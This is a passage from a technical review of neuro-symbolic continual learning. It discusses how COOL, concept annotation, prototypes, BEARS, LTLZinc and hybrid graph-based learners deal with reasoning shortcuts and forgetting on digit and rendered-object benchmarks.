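COOL needs few annotated examples for these gains, about 30 per task on the even digits and 12 on CLE4EVR. So few can be enough because each task has few concepts. The 12 CLE4EVR images show 24 objects in only two colours, and on the even digits the rules help identify the digits. COOL's running time and memory use are close to DER's.

Marconato and colleagues chose the settings for each method, such as the weights in its loss, in a less realistic way. They used validation data from all tasks, which a system that meets its tasks one after another would not have. This practice is common in the field, and there is evidence that it inflates results. In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2024) tuned methods on one series of tasks and tested them on another with the same structure but different data. Over more than 8,000 experiments,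 most of the leading methods performed worse than their published results, and the gap was clearest for the newest ones. Cha and Cho did not test COOL or DER++.

Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024) reported more reassuring results in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*. They compared five tuning approaches on five replay methods, including ER and DER++, and no tuning approach was consistently better than the others. Tuning on the first task alone worked about as well as tuning on all the tasks.

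However, that finding may not hold on benchmarks with shortcuts, where a developer who checked only the labels could not tell a setting that yields correct concepts from one that doesn't. The developer would have to use some of the annotated examples for validation. Tuning still seems unlikely to explain gaps as large as 65 points in concept accuracy, but it might explain the small ones, and the absolute figures for every method are probably somewhat too high.

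The bigger limitation is that the benchmarks use easily recognised data, MNIST digits and computer-generated objects, in series of only nine, two and five tasks. In *LTLZinc*, Lorello, Manginas and colleagues (2025), who built a competing tool for generating benchmarks, describe the three as simple domains with short series, in which separate groups of classes appear one at a time. Real data streams are messier, and classes recur. According to Lorello and colleagues, experiments on other benchmarks have exposed weaknesses in standard continual-learning methods when this happens.

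Simple images let researchers attribute a failure to forgetting or to a shortcut rather than to difficulty recognising what is in the image. The calculation that predicts 6.0% for a shortcut on MNAdd-Shortcut would not be feasible with photographs. The underlying problem may not be limited to digits and coloured shapes, however. Lorello and colleagues point to ConCon, an image benchmark in which a different misleading cue accompanies the correct rule in each task. Standard methods forgot little on it, but they relied on the misleading cues more than models trained on all the data together, even when they could store every earlier example. The ConCon comparison does not show whether COOL would help, because nobody annotated concepts or supplied rules for it.

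## How far concept annotation goes, and what later studies offer instead

COOL depends on annotated concepts wherever shortcuts are possible. A dozen annotated images per task were enough for it to get most concepts right on CLE4EVR. Whether so few would be enough elsewhere depends largely on how much annotating one image helps COOL recognize concepts in others.

### When a few annotations are enough

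In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues call concept annotation the most direct remedy for shortcuts, but "neither cheap nor perfect". Data sets seldom include concept labels, so people have to add them. In the worst case, they would have to annotate every possible combination of concepts, because a flexible enough network can fit the annotated combinations and still misread the rest. Two digits have only 100 combinations. BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images used to predict which driving actions are safe, has 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether there is a pedestrian or a red light. That makes about two million combinations, although many would never occur on a road.

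The worst case is a network that processes the whole input together. If people annotate only the pair 4 and 6 in the task with even digits, the network could classify both digits correctly there and still misread a 4 and an 8 as a 9 and a 3, which also add up to 12. A network that classifies each digit separately cannot make this error, because it reads the same image of a 4 the same way whatever is next to it. The annotations then need to cover at most ten digits instead of 100 pairs, and the rules may determine some of those digits. COOL had this advantage in the 2023 experiments. In a street scene, separating the objects requires a person to draw boxes around them or a detector to find them, and the detector introduces its own errors.

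The 2026 overview has a table that lists ten remedies and whether each prevented all shortcuts in tests. Concept annotation did so on digit sums, Kandinsky patterns (arrangements of simple coloured shapes) and the rendered objects of CLEVR, but not on BDD-OIA. Researchers have tried three of the other remedies on BDD-OIA (prototypes, abductive learning and a term that encourages varied concept predictions), and none prevented all shortcuts.

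Even on digit sums, choosing the right digits to annotate is not enough. In theory, annotating one even and one odd digit removes all 35 shortcuts on MNIST-EvenOdd. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) annotated every 4 and every 9 in the training data, but DeepProbLog still got almost all the concepts wrong. Its concept F1 score, which combines precision and recall and averages them over the digits, was 1%. A model that recognised only 4s and 9s, but did so perfectly, would have scored 20%, so DeepProbLog had not properly learned even the annotated digits.

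That looks more like a failure of training than a remaining ambiguity, because only the correct reading fitted both the sums and the annotations. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia added a term that rewards using many different digits, DeepProbLog's score rose to 96%, but a model trained with the Semantic Loss reached only 31% with the same combination. Counting the shortcuts therefore gives the minimum number of annotations that could work, but a developer may need more.

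### Getting more out of each annotation

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own remedy is to build prototypes from a few labelled examples. Their network turns each image into a vector, and the prototype of a concept value, such as the digit 4, is the average vector of its labelled examples. The probability of each value then depends on how close a new image is to the prototypes:

$$p_\theta(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z - \mu_c \rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert z - \mu_{c'} \rVert^2)}$$

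Here $z$ is the vector of image $x$, and $\mu_c$ is the prototype of value $c$. If $z$ is at squared distance 1 from the prototype for 4, at squared distance 3 from the prototype for 9, and far from the others, the image is a 4 with probability of about 0.88.

In an ordinary network, an unlabelled image changes the parameters only according to the rules. When unlabelled images greatly outnumber labelled ones, they can outweigh the annotations. With prototypes, the labelled examples influence every update, because the probabilities for an unlabelled image depend on its distance from them. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's example, the vector for a picture of a dog lies closest to the dog prototype. The size of the training signal was about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and almost zero for "shark", compared with about 1.0 for each in an ordinary network.

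With one labelled image per digit, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 score on MNIST-EvenOdd from 4% to 96%. Pretraining an ordinary network on the same images and more than 150 altered copies gave only 55%. On a task with Kandinsky patterns, prototypes reached 94%, but pretraining reached 91%, so most of the gain there came from having labelled images rather than from using prototypes. The method also needs an example of nearly every concept value. The score on the Kandinsky task fell to 65% without examples of one value and to 42% without examples of two.

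The results on BDD-OIA are much weaker. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 images with all 21 concepts, making more than 2,600 judgements. The concept F1 score rose from 8% to 16%, but it varied by about 15 points between runs, so the gain may be chance. The evidence that the model merged fewer distinct concepts is stronger, since a measure of this merging fell from 82% to 35%.

In theory, labelling one example per value leaves no more shortcuts than labelling every occurrence, provided that all images of a value lie closest to the same prototype. Handwritten digits may nearly meet this condition, but pedestrians at different distances, half hidden by parked cars, probably don't. The experiments also trained on all the data at once. If tasks arrived one after another, each round of training would move the vectors, so the developer would have to recompute the prototypes from stored images.

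Annotation also helps more if people annotate the right examples, but an ordinary neuro-symbolic model is little help in choosing them because it is confident even about wrong concepts. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) propose training several networks one after another. They train each network to predict the labels well and to make concept predictions that differ from those of the earlier networks. BEARS then averages the networks' predictions.

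If one network mistakes pedestrians for red lights and another mistakes red lights for pedestrians, their average prediction is split evenly between the two concepts. It stays certain about green lights because both networks agree on them. A single DeepProbLog network cannot express this uncertainty without losing accuracy, because it treats the concepts as independent.

Marconato and colleagues tested this on sums of the digits 0 to 4, chosen so that a model could identify only the 0 from the data. DeepProbLog got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 2% for the sums and 69% for the digits. BEARS reduced the error to 37% for the digits but raised it to 9% for the sums. On BDD-OIA, it reduced the error for concepts from 84% to 58%. These errors are still large, so the probabilities are more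 useful for deciding which concepts to check than for estimating how often the model is right.

BEARS's uncertainty estimates do seem useful for choosing what to annotate. In a test on Kandinsky patterns, the researchers began with ten annotated red squares and then requested annotations for the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. With BEARS, concept accuracy exceeded 90% after 50 requests. It levelled off at around 75% when they chose objects at random, and using DeepProbLog's own uncertainty worked no better than that. However, the test covered only one data set, and BEARS's training time grows with the number of networks, usually five to ten. COOL could carry this uncertainty from one task to the next, because it stores probabilities instead of single answers, but the BEARS experiments did not include a series of tasks.

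### Replacing human annotation

A second set of labels can sometimes replace concept annotation. Suppose each pair in the task with even digits were labeled with its product as well as its sum. The shortcut with $t = 6$ maps a 4 and a 6 to a 6 and a 4, so the product is still 24. But it maps a 4 and an 8 to two 6s, which changes the product from 32 to 36. The other four shortcuts fail in similar ways, so only the correct reading remains. Training on both tasks jointly has the same effect as combining their rules, and fewer readings satisfy both rules than either one alone.

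The 2026 overview recommends pairing addition with multiplication, but its own example still allows a shortcut. In the example, one pair of digits has sum 9 and product 20, and another has sum 5 and product 6. A model could swap 4s with 5s and 2s with 3s without changing any answer, although the overview says that only the correct reading fits both pairs. Asking which digit is larger, instead of asking for the product, would rule out that swap but allow other shortcuts. The overview treats the design of suitable task combinations as an open problem.

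Joint training also needs the data for both tasks at once, which a continual learner doesn't have. Rehearsal partly makes up for this. If a later task contained the pair 0 and 1, the new sums and the stored ones together could expose a shortcut on the even digits. But COOL's concept rehearsal would then hinder the correction, because it penalises any departure from the earlier, wrong predictions. Getting the concepts right at the start therefore matters more for COOL than for plain rehearsal.

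Developers could also use foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data) to annotate the concepts. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues see some reason for optimism, since a model that learns to match huge numbers of images with captions probably has to distinguish colours and shapes. They also cite studies from 2025 in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts, and another in which language models devised concepts and programs for a task and reached high accuracy even though the concepts were badly defined. Foundation models have improved quickly since then, so those studies are a poor guide to current error rates.

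The kind of error matters as well as the rate. A developer might notice occasional random mistakes, because they would conflict with one another and with the rules, but a consistent mistake could do more harm. Annotating one even digit settles the other four, so an annotator that labelled every 4 as a 9 would lead the model to the $t = 9$ shortcut. All the training sums would still be right, and COOL would preserve the error.

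### Other studies of learning over time

Two studies from 2025 combine symbolic knowledge with a series of tasks. In LTLZinc, a benchmark generator by Lorello and colleagues, temporal rules determine which classes appear when. In one test with MNIST digits, zeros appeared in only one of ten rounds. In a similar test with CIFAR-100 photographs, plants appeared in one of 50. Lorello and colleagues used their knowledge of the stream to divide the replay store into equal parts, for example one for each stage of the temporal rule, so that common classes could not crowd out rare ones.

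At the end of training, a network using replay recognised 89% of the zeros with the best division and none without any division. The difference in average accuracy over all digits was much smaller, at 97% against 88%. On the photographs, the best method recognised 27% of the plants, and every method without the temporal knowledge recognised none.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of that knowledge. As Lorello and colleagues describe their training procedure, replay draws only on parts of the store that are inactive in the current round, and the baseline's undivided store counts as one part that is always active. If this description is literally correct, the baseline never replayed anything, which would explain why it did no better than a network without a store.

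Rare classes could still be a problem for COOL because every past example has the same chance of being stored. After 50 rounds of equal size, a store of 500 images would hold about ten from each round, too few to include one of each of the 15 kinds of plant in CIFAR-100.

LTLZinc doesn't test COOL, and its continual-learning tests reveal little about shortcuts. Each image is labelled with its class, and the rules only determine when classes appear, so the model doesn't have to work out concepts from a more general answer. LTLZinc's other tests involve reasoning over concepts to classify whole sequences of images. The researchers annotated every image in those tests because training often failed to converge unless the model first trained on image labels. Even with these labels, a model in one of the tests recognised 99% of the images but classified only 50% of the sequences correctly, no better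 than guessing.

Banayeeanzade and Rostami (2025), in *Hybrid Learners Do Not Forget*, avoid most of the forgetting by fixing the concepts before the first task. A pretrained detector identifies the objects in each image and their relations, such as a red triangle to the right of an orange one. For every class, the system stores the graph of objects and relations most typical of its training images. It recognises classes from old tasks by comparing graphs and uses an ordinary neural classifier for the newest task. The system has to be told which task an image belongs to.

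They tested the system on ten tasks with ten classes each, once with flat drawings and once with rendered objects:

| Method | Drawings, all tasks (%) | Rendered objects, all tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Experience Replay | 35.0 | 31.4 |
| Graph comparison alone | 67.2 | 64.6 |
| Hybrid system | 71.5 | 68.4 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 92.2 | 94.5 |

Graph comparison scored the same on a task immediately after learning it as at the end of the series, so it forgot nothing. Banayeeanzade and Rostami prove that it cannot forget if the detector stays fixed and, like the 2023 paper, they assume that concepts keep their meanings. But the proof leaves out the hard part of COOL's problem, which is learning new colours and shapes while keeping the old ones. Here the detector can already recognise every kind of object it will need. The trade-off is lower accuracy on new tasks, where graph comparison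 scored about 67% on the drawings and the neural classifier about 91%.

Banayeeanzade and Rostami report only label accuracy, so their results do not show how often the detector identified objects correctly. They compare their system with methods including Experience Replay, EWC and LwF, but not with COOL. The prototype and BEARS papers do not test COOL either, so none of these studies replicates the 2023 results.

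Reusing concepts can also fail outside image classification. The 2026 overview describes a reinforcement-learning agent that has to collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it reaches a door. The agent can confuse the two objects without losing reward, because both play the same role in the task. The confusion matters if the agent later has to fetch only the gem. The overview reports that such swaps can harm transfer to new tasks.

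Models that have to learn their own rules have more ways to go wrong. In another of the overview's examples, a concept bottleneck model has to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. It could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and learn to subtract the second from the first. If the training data never contain an even digit followed by an odd one, this gives the right answer for every training example, but for a pair such as 2 and 3 it gives −1. Annotating the digits would correct how the model reads them, but the model might still learn the wrong rule.

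Forgetting concepts also has different consequences when the rules are learned. The COOL team's 2022 workshop paper measured this forgetting in bottleneck models, which learn their final step. If such a model starts to confuse two attributes, further training can adjust that step to compensate. DeepProbLog's rules are fixed, so it can only get the labels right again by changing how it predicts the concepts, either returning to the correct predictions or learning another shortcut.
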